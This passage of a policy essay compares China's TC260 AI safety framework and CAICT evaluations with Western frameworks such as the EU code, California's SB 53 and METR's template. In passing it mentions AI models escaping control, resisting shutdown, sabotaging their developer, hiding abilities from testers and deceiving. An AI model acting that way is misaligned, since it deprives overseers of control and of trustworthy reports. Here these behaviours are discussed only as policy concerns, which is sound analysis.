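Publishing a safety test lets outsiders find mistakes in it. Chinese testers publish some results but often leave out the models' names, so customers can't tell which models to avoid. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* discusses an earlier round in which CAICT, a state think tank, found high risks in Chinese models but kept most of the results anonymous.

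Chinese practice has also changed since June. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on using the Kimi models for cyberattacks. The results in the next edition of the index could therefore be different.

### Four differences examined

**Breadth.** Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 of the Framework, from lost jobs to nuclear weapons, whereas SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks. They differ partly because they are different kinds of document. NIST's framework is as broad as TC260's, and the EU covers biased lending in the AI Act's high-risk rules. China puts in one document what Western governments divide among several. A single list lets a ministry see the full range of risks, but it doesn't show which ones deserve the most money and attention.

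Chinese and Western frameworks do differ on content control. TC260 lists the production of illegal information among the risks of an attack on a model, and Chinese law makes a great deal of political speech illegal. The recommended standard for generative AI services lists 31 content and service risks to test for, starting with violations of "socialist core values". A developer can therefore fail a Chinese safety review because its chatbot discusses the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Western governments also try to influence what models write. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework, and told federal agencies to buy only models it considers ideologically neutral. But American companies can still sell models that fail this neutrality test to the public.

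California relies mainly on disclosure to the public and China on disclosure to the state, with the EU in between. A developer that follows the EU code gives its full reports to the AI Office and may publish only a summary, which resembles a Chinese filing. California's SB 53 also lets developers black out trade secrets, and it requires them to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Chinese public still learns much less, because the published entry for a model contains nothing about its safety tests.

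TC260 grades applications, whereas Western thresholds mostly concern what the underlying model can do. Regulators need both methods, because each can miss risks that the other catches. Suppose a small company offers 50 customers a chatbot that could help them make a biological weapon. A regulator that gave most weight to the chatbot's ordinary setting and small scale might give it a low grade, but the model would count as dangerous under Google DeepMind's framework. A national bank's loan program might get a high grade from TC260 but wouldn't come near any of Google DeepMind's thresholds.

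Western thresholds are also often inexact. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable, and METR's template shows that this is possible. In the template, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold when it can solve, with a 50% success rate, problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. A number like this can quickly become outdated. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks without human guidance, so it had very likely passed the threshold within a year of the template's publication. But even an outdated number lets outsiders see that a model has passed the threshold, which they can't do when the threshold is defined by a word like "significant".

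### Agreement on loss of control and agents

Chinese and Western documents now agree most closely on models that escape human control. The EU code makes this one of the four risks that developers must address, SB 53 includes it in its definition of a catastrophe, and Google DeepMind plans for models that might resist being changed or shut down. In version 3.0, TC260 calls for research into shared international rules on catastrophic AI risks. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 had already suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations in version 2.0.

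METR's template also gives developers much the same advice on AI agents as TC260 gives companies, which is to limit agents to the permissions they need, monitor them and require human oversight of important decisions. The template mainly addresses the risk of an agent sabotaging the company that built it, while TC260 focuses more on stolen credentials and poisoned tools in ordinary businesses.

China and the West can agree on the danger of advanced AI but still disagree about how urgent it is and who should set the rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. On 14 September 2026, the day TC260 published version 3.0, China's foreign ministry sharply criticised an essay by Anthropic's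 chief executive, Dario Amodei, that presented AI as a race between democracies and authoritarian states. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal part in setting standards.

### Safety policy or control policy

Some observers see the Chinese approach as a serious attempt to make AI safe. Sheehan and Singer think the Framework is aimed mainly at Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, so it is more likely to reflect officials' real views than a document written for diplomats. The Framework's treatment of extreme risks has also expanded with each version, and Zhou's appointment gives a specialist in those risks influence over future standards.

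Lee sees a conflict between the Party's immediate concern, that AI could weaken its control of information and society, and its industrial policy, which pushes for rapid adoption. She cites a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed political security first among AI's risks, including fake videos of leaders that might cause unrest, and proposed stronger Party leadership instead of slower development. The government wants AI agents and other smart devices to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030. Lee argues that people who work on extreme risks have far less power than the security and industrial ministries.

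Version 3.0 of the Framework supports her view, since in it TC260 calls promoting AI innovation "the first priority". There may also be a bureaucratic motive, since Geopolitechs suggests that the annual updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. A cynic could describe Western frameworks similarly, because the companies that write them also profit from releasing models and have weakened their promises under competitive pressure.

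Lee's reading explains China's binding rules better than the serious reading does. Most of those rules concern content, personal data and social stability, and a chatbot that says the wrong thing about politics is a more immediate danger to a Chinese developer than one that hides its abilities from testers. But Lee's reading doesn't explain why TC260 would describe deceptive models in such detail, since censors have little use for that. The serious reading fits the voluntary guidance and the standards now in preparation.

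TC260's next standards will be better evidence of China's priorities than its principles are. If the working group adds tests for deception and resistance to shutdown to the CAC's pre-launch review of generative AI, China will have a stronger check on dangerous models than California has. If the review still focuses on forbidden topics, Lee will have been right about the priorities.
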